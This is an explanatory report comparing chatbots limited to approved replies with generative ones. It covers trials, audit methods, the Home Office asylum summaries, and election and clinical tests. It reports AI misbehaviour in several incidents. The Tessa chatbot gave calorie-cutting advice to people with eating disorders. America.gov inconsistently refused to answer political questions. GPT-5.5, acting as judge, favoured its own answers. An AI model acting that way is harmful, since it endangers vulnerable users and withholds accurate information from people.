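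Participants found the staged version more natural to talk to, rating it 4.0 out of 5, compared with 3.0 and 3.2 for the others. Its messages were shorter, averaging 230 characters against 409 and 635, which probably made it feel more like a conversation. It also had a long-term memory that the others lacked, so the stages may not explain the higher rating. Still, a chatbot can evidently keep to a fixed order without feeling stiff, which matters to operators who want a reviewer to be able to trace the conversation's path.

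### Therabot and the missing comparison

Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College, generates its own replies without having to keep to approved text. Its developers trained it on therapist-patient dialogues that experts had prepared. C4TBH, a research centre at Dartmouth, summarises a 2025 trial of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Some used Therabot for four weeks with daily prompts and could continue for another four without them. The rest went on a waiting list.

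Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns related to eating disorders. These improvements were significantly greater than those in the waitlist group. Users rated their satisfaction at 5.3 out of 7, and Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* reports that their trust in Therabot was comparable to trust in a professional.

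These results are impressive for a system that writes freely, but the trial tested it under close supervision. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate responses, such as medical advice. The researchers warn that generative chatbots can become dangerous to people in a crisis if no clinician oversees them.

The trial also doesn't test whether generated replies work better than scripted ones, because its control group was a waiting list. People on a waiting list get no exercises, daily prompts or chance to talk about their troubles, and they know they aren't being helped yet. A scripted chatbot could provide everything they lack except the generated wording. To find out what that wording adds, researchers would have to give the control group a scripted version of the same treatment.

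QuitBot's pilot trial shows how much the choice of control group matters. Three months after joining, 31% of people with the scripted QuitBot reported that they had not smoked for 30 days, compared with 7% of those still waiting for access and 35% of those who received SmokefreeTXT, a free text-message programme from the US National Cancer Institute. The difference between QuitBot and SmokefreeTXT was not statistically significant.

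Bricker and colleagues emphasise a more favourable but misleading comparison among people who completed their programme, in which 63% of QuitBot users had stopped smoking, against 38% of those who got text messages. Completing QuitBot required 42 days of conversations, while the text messages arrived whether or not anyone answered. People who start smoking again are likely to stop opening an app, so those who finished QuitBot were probably already doing better.

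Combining trials hasn't settled whether rule-based chatbots or those that use large language models do more to reduce depression. Du, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, pooled 15 studies and found that rule-based chatbots reduced depression by 0.27 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.51). The estimate for chatbots that use large language models was higher, at 0.41, but its interval ran from −0.73 to 1.55, which includes both serious harm and a very large benefit. The two estimates also come from different trials with different users and control groups.

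More recent research doesn't fill the gap. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, from April 2026, compared a generative therapy chatbot with ChatGPT and a control group, but didn't include a scripted version. A May 2026 review, *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots*, found that only 9 of 21 studies had measured satisfaction.

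The Woebot trial remains the most direct comparison of scripted and generated replies for satisfaction. Woebot Health reports that symptoms fell in both groups with no difference between them, but the trial was too small for this to mean much. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d standard deviations is roughly

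n = 15.7 ÷ d²

With about 80 people in each group, the Woebot trial could reliably detect only a difference of 0.44 or more. Detecting a difference of 0.14, the gap between the two pooled estimates for depression, would require about 800 people in each group. Recruiting that many is feasible, since Veeva's *An innovative conversational agent QuitBot for smoking cessation* lists a trial of the newer QuitBot with 1,647 participants. But that trial's control group again gets text messages, so it won't show what the generated answers add.

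## Auditing the system and controlling who can change it

Users can rarely tell whether an expert wrote the reply they are reading, so somebody else has to check. If a system sends only replies from an approved library, an auditor can check the wording of every message it has sent, but if a model writes the replies, the auditor usually has to judge them from a sample. Either way, the audit's findings hold only until somebody changes the system.

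### Matching every message to an approved reply

An audit of a selection system starts with a register of the library. The register has a row for each version of each reply, with its exact text, the person who approved it, the source it relies on, and the dates it entered and left use. The auditor reads every reply in use, asks the approvers about doubtful ones, and looks for replies whose source has changed since approval.

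Software can add a cryptographic hash to each row. The hash is a short code computed from the text, and changing even a comma produces a different code. The auditor can compare hashes to confirm that the library on the server is the one the experts signed, without rereading it.

The auditor then compares the register with what users received:

1. The system logs each message at the last point before it reaches the user, with the time, the reply's number and any slot values.
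2. Software finds the version of that reply that was in use at the time.
3. It checks that the experts approved that combination of slot values, and fills the template with them.
4. It compares the result with the logged message, character by character, and lists every mismatch.

This check covers every message, so it has no sampling error. The amount the auditor has to read also depends on how much the library changes, not on how many people use the service. If experts revise 20 replies of 50 words in a month, the auditor reads 1,000 words, whether the service sent ten thousand messages or ten million.

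An operator can run the same comparison on each message before sending it, and block any that don't match. The log shouldn't be the only evidence, because a faulty system could leave messages out of it. Staff can write to the chatbot from ordinary accounts, save the replies, and check that they all appear in the log.

Auditors can check verbatim extraction in much the same way, by matching passages instead of whole replies, but this won't reveal whether a passage leaves out an exception. When a model rewords text or writes its own, auditors can't check its output by matching it against approved text.

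### Judging whether the reply fitted

A message that matches approved content can still be the wrong reply to the question. Someone has to read questions and replies together to find these selection errors, but a busy service has too many conversations to read them all.

Suppose reviewers read 400 conversations chosen at random and find that 12 replies, or 3%, didn't fit. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.7% to 5.2%. For a service that sends 1,000 replies a day, that means about 17 to 52 replies a day that don't fit. Halving the interval's width would take about four times as many conversations.

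A random sample of conversations may contain too few emergencies to show how the system handles them. If one conversation in 500 includes an emergency, a sample of 400 will contain fewer than one on average. Reviewers therefore need a separate sample of messages that contain words such as "bleeding" or "overdose". They should also read some of the messages that got a fallback, to check whether the library had an answer.

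A plausible reply can sway reviewers, so it helps if they see only the question and pick a reply from the library before learning which one the system sent. A finite library also lets them group questions by the reply they received. In a list of 30 questions that all received the reply on penicillin allergy, one about a nut allergy is easy to spot.

### What 2,207 clean messages can prove

When a model writes the replies, reviewers have to judge the wording as well as whether each reply fits the conversation. In the Woebot trial, the company's own staff reviewed all 2,207 generated messages. Campellone and colleagues report that two people checked each message and the trial's principal investigator settled any disagreement. All the messages passed, meaning they gave no medical advice or diagnosis, used no offensive language and didn't answer off-topic questions.

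To work out what a clean result proves, suppose that each message has the same probability p of failing and that failures are independent. The probability of seeing no failures in n messages is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that would produce such a result only 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

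p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 2,207 messages, it means the true failure rate could be as high as 0.14%, or about 1,360 in a million. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, reviewers would need 30,000 clean messages. If two people each spent 20 seconds on every message, the review would take about 330 hours of work in total. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take three million clean messages.

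Even the 0.14% depends on two generous assumptions. One is that failures are independent, although messages to the same user tend to resemble each other. If we count people instead of messages, none of the 81 people assigned to the generative version received a failing message, so the rule gives an upper limit of 3.7% of users over two weeks. Before the trial, testers played 42 invented users and saw no violations, which rules out only rates above about 7% of such users.

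The other assumption is that later users will resemble those in the trial. Campellone and colleagues excluded anyone who reported a plan or intent to kill themselves, or who had attempted suicide in the previous year, so the trial included few conversations in which a bad message could do the most harm. A new model or a new prompt would also require a new sample.

The result also depends on the criteria. Reviewers judged four of the messages that passed to be undesirable. Three were Spanish replies to one user who had written in Spanish, all in one session. The fourth suggested to a user who had mentioned only being hungover that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories." A clinician might well have called that reply a failure, but none of the criteria covered it.

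Counting all four as failures would make the observed rate 0.18% and raise the upper limit to about 0.4%. Campellone and colleagues call the Spanish replies a "guardrail break" in their discussion, although their results list no failures. They also conclude that no safety-related hallucination occurred, but none of the criteria covered whether a message was true.

An operator should therefore write the criteria before the review, include accuracy and suitability among them, and have somebody outside the company apply them.

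### Answers that change between days

Testing a question once shows only what the system answered that time. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, therefore asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, which Full Fact published in 2026, covers 22 questions on subjects including voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Fact checkers scored the answers on five criteria, including whether a chatbot gave materially the same answer over time and to different wordings of the question.

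Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented old information as current, and several gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. Full Fact found only a handful of clear inconsistencies, including one case in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer.

Occasional errors are hard to catch. Suppose a chatbot gets a question wrong on one day in ten, at random. A single test has a 90% chance of missing the problem, and a week of daily tests has a 48% chance. It takes 29 days of daily tests to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

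Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures how often models get easy questions right every time. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports a best score of 92.4%. Even a model that answers a question correctly 99.9% of the time has only about a 90% chance of getting it right 100 times in a row.

A selection system can also change its answers, for example after an update to the model that matches questions to replies, but checking the update is much easier than with generated text. Suppose staff keep 2,000 real questions and run them again after each update. If 60 get a different reply, a reviewer has to read only those 60. With generated text, nearly every reply may have new wording, so somebody has to judge all 2,000 again or trust a model to do it.

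### The Home Office's asylum summaries

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses its Asylum Case Summarisation tool to generate summaries of asylum interview transcripts for the caseworkers who decide the claims. Errors in these summaries can be very serious. The transcripts are records, not approved content, but the problem of checking the output is the same.

In the pilot, specialists read every summary before a caseworker saw it. They removed the 9% that were inaccurate or missing information, according to the Home Office evaluation quoted in Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025). The tool went to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published that October, reports that specialists checked only 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July. Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign group, wants a ban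 on AI in immigration decisions, but it based its findings on ministers' answers and freedom of information responses.

The 0.3% is an estimate, because the Home Office hasn't disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) calculates it by dividing the 203 summaries that specialists checked by about 70,000 cases, which is four months of the Home Office's average of 17,515 a month. Of the 203 summaries, 45 (22%) failed the first review. A second review covered 56 summaries that had failed or that reviewers had flagged, and 30 of them failed again, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*.

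A sample of 203 summaries is large enough to show a problem. If specialists chose them at random, the 95% confidence interval for the first-review failure rate runs from about 17% to 28%. That would mean 12,000 to 20,000 failures among 70,000 summaries. But checking only 0.3% of the summaries leaves nearly all of the faulty ones in use. The pilot had a safeguard that the full service lacks, so the pilot's results don't show how safe the full service is.

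The 9% and 22% aren't directly comparable, because the criteria changed. Illingworth reports that a summary now fails if specialists don't consider it useful for getting to know the case, or if it scores 2 or below for consistency. In the pilot, missing information was also a reason to remove a summary. Specialists now score whether a summary leaves out the most important facts, but a low score for that can't fail it by itself.

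Caseworkers can report bad summaries to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months. If thousands of summaries were faulty, nearly all of them went unnoticed or unreported. In the pilot, the summaries didn't show where in the transcript each fact came from, which made errors harder to notice.

Ministers reply that caseworkers still read every document and that the tool saves 23 minutes per transcript. Illingworth notes that the evaluation measured this saving in time spent reviewing transcripts, so he thinks the summary must be replacing some of that reading. The summary could also help caseworkers read faster, and the figures don't separate these two effects. The Home Office has ruled out an independent audit for now because the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration".

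In March 2026, a spokesperson responded to a legal opinion by saying that AI "will not decide asylum claims" and would support trained officials, according to a news report carried by Newswav. The spokesperson said this before the October findings and didn't address the failure rate.

### How Tessa began to give diet advice

Tessa was a chatbot meant to help prevent eating disorders. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University, helped lead the team that built it, with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity. The version her team tested could send only prewritten replies. "By design it, it couldn't go off the rails," she says in Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023).

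The company Cass ran Tessa for NEDA as a free service. In 2022, Cass upgraded its systems and added what its founder, Michiel Rauws, calls an "enhanced question and answer feature", which used generative AI to write new answers.

The first known complaint came that October. Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating disorders charity, sent screenshots in which Tessa told her to choose healthy snacks over unhealthy ones such as crisps. Rauws says this text was prewritten, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denies that her team wrote it. Rauws says that in early 2023 NEDA reported another answer that broke its guidelines, this time from the generative feature. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, says she doesn't know which incident he means.

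Meanwhile, NEDA had decided to close its telephone helpline. *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) reports that six paid staff and about 200 volunteers had dealt with nearly 70,000 people in the previous year. In March 2023, Thompson told the volunteers that NEDA would "begin to pivot" to Tessa. She later said the decisions about the helpline and the chatbot were separate and that people had confused them.

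In late May, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Its answer included resources for "healthy eating habits". When she asked for details, it advised her to lose one to two pounds a week, eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and keep a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. This is ordinary diet advice, but it can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder.

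Maxwell says NEDA officials first called her story a lie in a social media post, then deleted the post after she sent screenshots. Alexis Conason, a psychologist, got similar answers from the chatbot. On 30 May, less than 24 hours after receiving the screenshots, NEDA announced that it had taken Tessa down.

NEDA and Cass disagree about who authorised the change. Rauws says NEDA's contract covered it. Thompson says Cass never told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved it. An outsider can't settle this without the contract and the organisations' correspondence. The AI Incident Database's *Cass* page lists Cass as the chatbot's developer and both Cass and NEDA as deployers.

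Both accounts describe a failure of control. If Rauws is right, NEDA accepted a feature it didn't understand or test. If Thompson is right, a supplier could turn a chatbot with prewritten replies into a generative one without its client noticing for months.

### Controls that would have caught the change

Several inexpensive controls could have stopped the diet advice or revealed the new feature much earlier.

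| Control | What it would have done in Tessa's case |
|---|---|
| Software blocks any message that matches no approved reply | Maxwell would have received a fallback message instead of the calorie advice. |
| Staff compare the full message log with the register every day | The first generated answer would have appeared in the list of mismatches. |
| A named person at NEDA must sign off every new version | Cass would have had to describe the upgrade before releasing it. |
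| Staff put fixed test questions to the live chatbot every day | "How do you support people with eating disorders?" would have been an obvious one to include. |
| Any reply that nobody recognises triggers a full check | The snack advice would have led to a search for other unknown text in October 2022. |

The comparison has to cover every message to catch a change quickly. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's messages come from a new generative feature. A person reading 20 random messages a day will take five or six days on average to find one, and may not recognise it as generated. Software that compares every message will flag the first one.

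The operator, or someone independent of the supplier, should control the block and the register. If Cass had run both, the same upgrade could have switched off the block or added generated replies to the approved list. Changes to the model, prompt, threshold or fallback should also require sign-off, because they can change what users read even if the library stays the same.

A register would also have settled the dispute over the snack advice. If the reply was prewritten, its row would show who approved it, and if it had no row, the software should not have sent it.

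The shutdown was fast. But an operator that has closed its other services may hesitate to switch off a faulty chatbot, so it should have a replacement ready. For a selection system, the replacement could be the last approved version of the library and software.

### Who approves the content

These controls protect whatever the approver wants the system to say. They don't help if the approver has an interest in withholding correct information, as the dispute over America.gov illustrates.

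President Trump launched the US government's chatbot on 29 September 2026. It runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, and some of its answers contradicted him. When asked about the 2020 presidential election, which Joe Biden won, the chatbot replied that official sources didn't show that widespread fraud had changed the outcome.

The chatbot's answers began to change while Trump was still speaking at the launch, according to *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026). It started replying that it couldn't answer "political questions", including whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies. On 30 September, it declined to discuss past elections but still contradicted Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever, according to *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026).

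The refusals were inconsistent. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, reports that at about 9:15 that morning she asked who had won and got a refusal, while a colleague in Arkansas was told that Biden had won. By the time her article came out that afternoon, she was getting the original answers again.

Nobody outside the government has established why. Fortune's headline attributes the refusals to the White House, but The Straits Times says it is unclear whether the administration changed any settings. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, told Lotz there could be harmless reasons. The model might sometimes answer and sometimes refuse a question near the boundary of what it treats as too political. Gemini and Grok might also handle the question differently, and America.gov may reuse stored answers for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an organisation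 that evaluates AI, agreed that chance could explain the refusals but said guardrails could also be steering answers towards what the president or his party wants.

The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate and reliable information. Lotz asked the General Services Administration about the guardrails, but the agency didn't immediately respond.

Because the instructions and guardrails aren't public, an outsider can't tell a political decision from a technical quirk. The approved sources may be harder to manipulate than the instructions, because many agencies wrote the federal pages over many years and changing them would leave visible traces. But a single added instruction can keep the chatbot from using those pages on a given subject, and users would see only a polite refusal.

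A government could make such changes visible by publishing the instructions, the list of subjects the chatbot declines, and a dated record of who changed either. For a selection system, it could publish the whole library, so that anyone could see when a reply disappeared. Outside groups can also detect changes, though not the reasons for them, by asking the same questions every day from several places, as Full Fact does with commercial chatbots. Such records will matter more in early 2027, when the government plans to let people use America.gov to complete forms and applications, including enrolment in Medicare.

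### Liability and regulation

An operator can be liable for a wrong answer regardless of how its chatbot works. Jake Moffatt, the claimant in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares, discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that he could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if he had already travelled. The airline's policy, on another page of its website, didn't allow claims after travel.

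Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal disagreed, found the airline negligent, and ordered it to pay the customer about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another.

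The decision doesn't bind other courts. The tribunal reached it without knowing what kind of chatbot Air Canada used, so a prewritten reply with the same error would probably have led to the same result. Selecting from approved replies reduces the legal risk only if those replies are correct and the system sends the right ones. Moffatt had kept a screenshot, and a complete log gives an operator equally good evidence of what its chatbot sent.

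Mental health chatbots may also need approval as medical devices. In the United States, this depends largely on what the maker intends the product to do. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not cleared either version of Woebot used in the trial, and both the rules-based version and the generative one were investigational devices.

On 6 November 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI. The FDA had not yet authorised any such device, and the committee could only give advice. US law lets a maker submit a plan for later changes to a device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. Changes outside the plan may need a new review, and a maker would struggle to present a switch from prewritten to generated replies as a routine upgrade.

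Woebot Health closed its app on 30 June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, attributed the closure largely to the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorisation. She also said that AI was moving faster than the regulator, which had not yet worked out how to handle large language models. This is the company's own explanation, and other commercial reasons may have contributed. The public app had used prewritten replies, so limiting the text was not enough to make authorisation affordable. General chatbots not marketed as treatment can reach people seeking similar support without that authorisation.

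## What the limit costs and where it pays

Fixed text is easier to audit, but an operator also has to consider the correct answers that a less restricted system would have given. This loss is small for some tasks and very large for others.

### Tasks that approved text serves badly

Approved text works best when many people ask the same question and one answer suits them all, and it works badly when the answer depends on several rules at once. If ten yes-or-no facts about a household affect a benefit claim, experts could need up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 replies to cover every case. Ordinary software, such as a tax calculator, can combine rules without a language model, but somebody has to program each rule first.

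Ive and colleagues, who favour extraction, accept that some questions require combining several sections of a document or adapting its conditions to one case. A sample question in their paper is about which tests to run, how to start treatment and when to call in a specialist for a 68-year-old with diabetes, high blood pressure, swollen ankles and signs of failing kidneys.

Unusual personal circumstances cause a related problem, because somebody has to work out which rule applies. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, measured how much harder this is than knowing the rules. They gave ten AI systems three kinds of task in Chinese:

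- On 319 multiple-choice questions about guideline recommendations, the systems scored 0.975 to 0.997 out of 1.
- On 852 short cases that stated the clinical question, they scored 0.292 to 0.658.
- On 365 full laboratory reports that didn't state the patient's problem, they scored 0.182 to 0.447.

With the laboratory reports, the systems identified the relevant findings fairly well (0.770 on average) but did badly at matching them to evidence (0.165) and making recommendations (0.160). The scoring was strict: a case lost all its points for one safety-critical error, and matching evidence included naming a source. Even so, a library of guideline recommendations would have supplied only what the systems already knew but applied badly, so an operator who restricts them gives up fewer good answers on such cases than we might expect.

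Long conversations are hard for a different reason, which is that an expert writing a reply in advance can't know what a user will have said before receiving it. If a user mentions a pregnancy and asks about painkillers ten messages later, the software can take the pregnancy into account only if it has recorded it and the library has a version of the reply for pregnant users.

Approved text also lags behind events, because somebody has to write and check each update. General models can lag too. Luis Lozada, who runs the election-data organisation Democracy Works, points out in States United's *What Voters Deserve From AI* (2026) that these models aren't built to track a candidate who filed three days ago. Software can fill a new name or date into an approved template as soon as an official database changes. But when a new fact needs explaining, users have to wait for an expert or accept text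 that nobody has approved.

### Clinical tools against general models

The most direct comparisons of curated tools with general models come from medicine. OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI answer doctors' questions and rely heavily on retrieval from medical sources. Both generate their own replies, so the comparisons test grounded generation, not selection or verbatim extraction.

*Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024) found that OpenEvidence, which draws on specialised sources, gave relevant, evidence-based answers to 24% of clinical questions, compared with 2% to 10% for general models. The reviewers could tell which system had written each answer, which may have influenced their ratings.

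By late 2025, general-purpose models had overtaken specialized clinical tools, at least on benchmarks. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared them on 500 questions from MedQA, which imitates the American medical licensing exam, and 500 from HealthBench, which scores free-form answers against doctors' criteria.

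| System | MedQA | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.2% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.6% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.4% | 87.7% |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 75.2% |

The clinical tools scored only slightly lower on MedQA, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. On HealthBench, they fell behind most clearly on completeness, communication and awareness of context. Vishwanath and colleagues suggest that the tools may have retrieved the wrong material or used weaker underlying models, but could not check because neither company discloses how its system works. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, graded all the answers, and another OpenAI model came first.

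A journal version followed in June 2026, with newer models and the same overall result. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the dispute over it. Peer reviewers had worried that the general models might have seen the benchmark answers during training, so the researchers added 100 questions based on doctors' real queries. Three physicians rated each answer without knowing which system had written it.

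OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. It objected to the contaminated benchmarks and accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest, claiming they had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and published the paper after OpenEvidence refused. Eric Oermann, the senior author, stands by the results and says the team disclosed its interests as the rules required. UpToDate objected that the sample was small, that others couldn't reproduce the study and that it lacked a rigorous clinical standard. The researchers had published their scoring criteria and some sample questions but not the full set of real queries.

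Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, got the opposite result. They took 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence during one week in June 2026. In a blind test, 149 doctors compared pairs of answers to questions in their own specialties. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate was 24.7 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5's win rate was 21.1 points lower than its loss rate.

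OpenEvidence ran the survey, though Feng and colleagues have no affiliation with the company and chose the analysis beforehand. The company emailed 12,000 doctors, and only 1.2% completed the evaluation. About half of those who completed it had OpenEvidence accounts, and OpenEvidence's lead was smaller among those who didn't.

Each side did best on questions from its own users, since the real queries in the journal version came from a ChatGPT system for staff. Doctors may well take different questions to different tools. But this can't explain all of the difference in results, because OpenEvidence also beat the general models on HealthBench questions in Feng and colleagues' study, although it had scored lowest on that benchmark in 2025. Both the systems and the judges had changed by then. When Feng and colleagues had GPT-5.5 repeat the doctors' comparisons, it strongly favoured its own answers,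 which the doctors had ranked last. The HealthBench scores from 2025 therefore deserve less weight than the doctors' ratings in either study.

Exam questions can no longer separate these systems. TechTarget reported in September 2026 that OpenEvidence's latest model had answered all 660 questions in a MedQA test correctly, while Claude Fable 5 missed two, scoring 99.7%. OpenEvidence warned that such tests measure a model working alone, whereas doctors use these tools to support their own judgement. High scores also don't carry over reliably from one exam to another. In *From Small to Large* (2026), the strongest model scored 7.7 percentage points above the experts on MedQA but below them on MedMCQA, a similar benchmark.

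The ranking of systems on clinical cases depends on the task. In the Chinese benchmark, OpenEvidence came seventh of ten on the short cases and first on the laboratory reports, although Zhao and colleagues tested it through its website and the other systems under different conditions.

The NOHARM study measured harm directly, using 1,100 real clinical cases. According to Fortune (2026), 76.6% of the harmful errors across all the systems were omissions. If most harm comes from omissions, guaranteeing that every word is approved addresses only the smaller part of the problem. Doximity Ask, another tool for doctors, came first, but OpenEvidence's chief executive disputed its score and pointed out that the study had not been peer reviewed.

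None of this measures what happens to patients. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher, told Spichak that there is too little evidence to claim that any of these systems improves outcomes. The two main comparisons also left out follow-up questions, where a general model might gain most from being unrestricted. Adam Rodman, a doctor who directs AI programmes at a research centre, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case.

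### A rule for choosing

A simple formula can help an operator to decide. Suppose a right answer is worth V, a wrong one does harm H, and leaving a question unanswered costs L. The restricted system answers a share c of questions and gets a share e₁ of those answers wrong. The open system answers everything and gets a share e₂ wrong. The average value per question is then

restricted = c[(1 − e₁)V − e₁H] − (1 − c)L

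open = (1 − e₂)V − e₂H

All the inputs in this example are invented. Let c = 0.7, e₁ = 0.01, e₂ = 0.05, V = 1 and L = 0. The restricted system is worth 0.693 − 0.007H, and the open one is worth 0.95 − 0.05H. They are equal when 0.257 = 0.043H, so the restricted system is worth more when the harm of a wrong answer is more than about six times the value of a right one.

| Inputs | Restriction wins if H exceeds |
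|---|---|
| As above | 6.0 |
| The open system improves (e₂ = 0.02) | 22 |
| Unanswered questions have a cost (L = 0.2) | 7.4 |
| The library covers more questions (c = 0.9) | 1.4 |

Coverage matters as much as accuracy here, so an operator should estimate c from a log of real questions before building a restricted system. If e₂ fell below 0.007, the open system would give more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the restricted system, so it would be the better choice at any H. If H exceeds 99, even the restricted system does more harm than good with the original inputs, and the operator would do better to offer neither.

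The rule treats errors as independent, but an outdated approved reply misleads everyone who receives it, while a model's errors may be scattered. Giving a thousand voters in one county the same wrong date could change an election result. But staff can also fix the approved reply once for everyone.

It also ignores how easily users can detect an error. A garbled address does little damage because the user sees that something is wrong, but nothing alerts the user to a false deadline that looks plausible. An approval label could make a reply that doesn't fit the question even more convincing.

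Approved replies also provide accountability, because a named expert can explain why a reply was worded as it was and can correct it. Some organisations will accept lower coverage for that reason alone.

### Voting questions and angry emails

Questions about how to vote suit a restricted system unusually well. The answers are short and official, many people ask the same things, and a mistake can make someone lose their vote.

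Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) describes a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools before the US midterm elections. The researchers took the wording of their questions from popular Google searches. In a sample from October, 13.9% of answers on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers were outdated or inaccurate, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. McQue (2026) reported the findings for NPR on 2 November, the day before the elections, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

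Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards might have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The researchers had compared that interface's answers with the website's and found them similar, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers on elections.

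With these error rates and the same invented values for the other inputs, the break-even H is about 1.3 for the average chatbot (e₂ = 0.139) and 2.2 for ChatGPT (e₂ = 0.10). At an error rate of one in three, the restricted system is better even if wrong answers do no harm, because it gives more right answers. Counting only the errors that could mislead a voter (e₂ = 0.059) raises the break-even to 4.8. A right answer saves most people a few minutes on an official website, and losing a vote is surely more than five times as bad as losing those minutes. A refusal does little harm if it comes with a link to the election office.

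*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports similar error rates from a June test that put 15 ordinary voting questions for each of ten states to six models. In English, 12% of answers were outdated or inaccurate, and another 16% were incomplete or unclear. Two answers gave the wrong date for Election Day. Answers were accurate and complete 71% of the time in English but only 55% of the time in Spanish. The states were chosen because they had recent changes or disputes, so the national average may be better. Also, most of the queries went through developer interfaces.

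Answering the same 15 questions for all 50 states would take 750 replies, or 1,500 in two languages, which a small team could write and check. Questions about polling places would need a lookup by address. The rules sometimes differ between counties, and a court ruling can change a deadline overnight, so each reply would also need an expiry date and a person responsible for it.

States United, an organisation that supports state election officials, found much better results. In its tests, the rate of factual errors fell from 7–8% in autumn 2025 to zero in a second round in 2026. If there are no errors, open generation is the better choice under the rule, however much harm an error would do. But ChatGPT still gave incomplete lists of candidates for governor almost 90% of the time. The three tests used different questions and standards, so they can't show whether accuracy improved or worsened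 during the year.

Open generation is better for other tasks, such as making an angry email to a colleague sound more polite. No library can contain the reply, because nobody else has written that email, so c is zero and the restricted system is worth −L. Even if one rewrite in five were bad, the open system would be worth 0.8 − 0.2H, which is positive if H is below 4. H is probably well below 1, because the user reads the rewrite before sending it and can discard a bad one.

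### Restricting only the risky turns

An operator can restrict only some of a chatbot's replies to approved content, as Parlant's strict mode for sensitive subjects allows. A router, like the one in GOV.UK Chat, decides for each message whether the restriction applies.

The rule shows why this is attractive. With the original invented inputs, suppose the chatbot answers the 70% of questions that the library covers from approved text and generates the rest. Its value per question is

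0.7(0.99 − 0.01H) + 0.3(0.95 − 0.05H) = 0.978 − 0.022H

This beats open generation at any H. It also beats declining the uncovered questions as long as H is below 19, but above that the chatbot should decline them. The threshold is probably lower in practice, because uncovered questions tend to be unusual and models may get more of them wrong. If the error rate on those questions were 10%, the threshold would fall to 9.

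Large chatbots already do something similar for elections. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced on 20 October that ChatGPT now displays information on registration, deadlines and voting locations that Democracy Works compiles with state and local officials. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a banner on Claude's website that directs people with questions about these topics to TurboVote, a Democracy Works service. The banner adds an approved source but doesn't restrict what Claude writes in its own answer.

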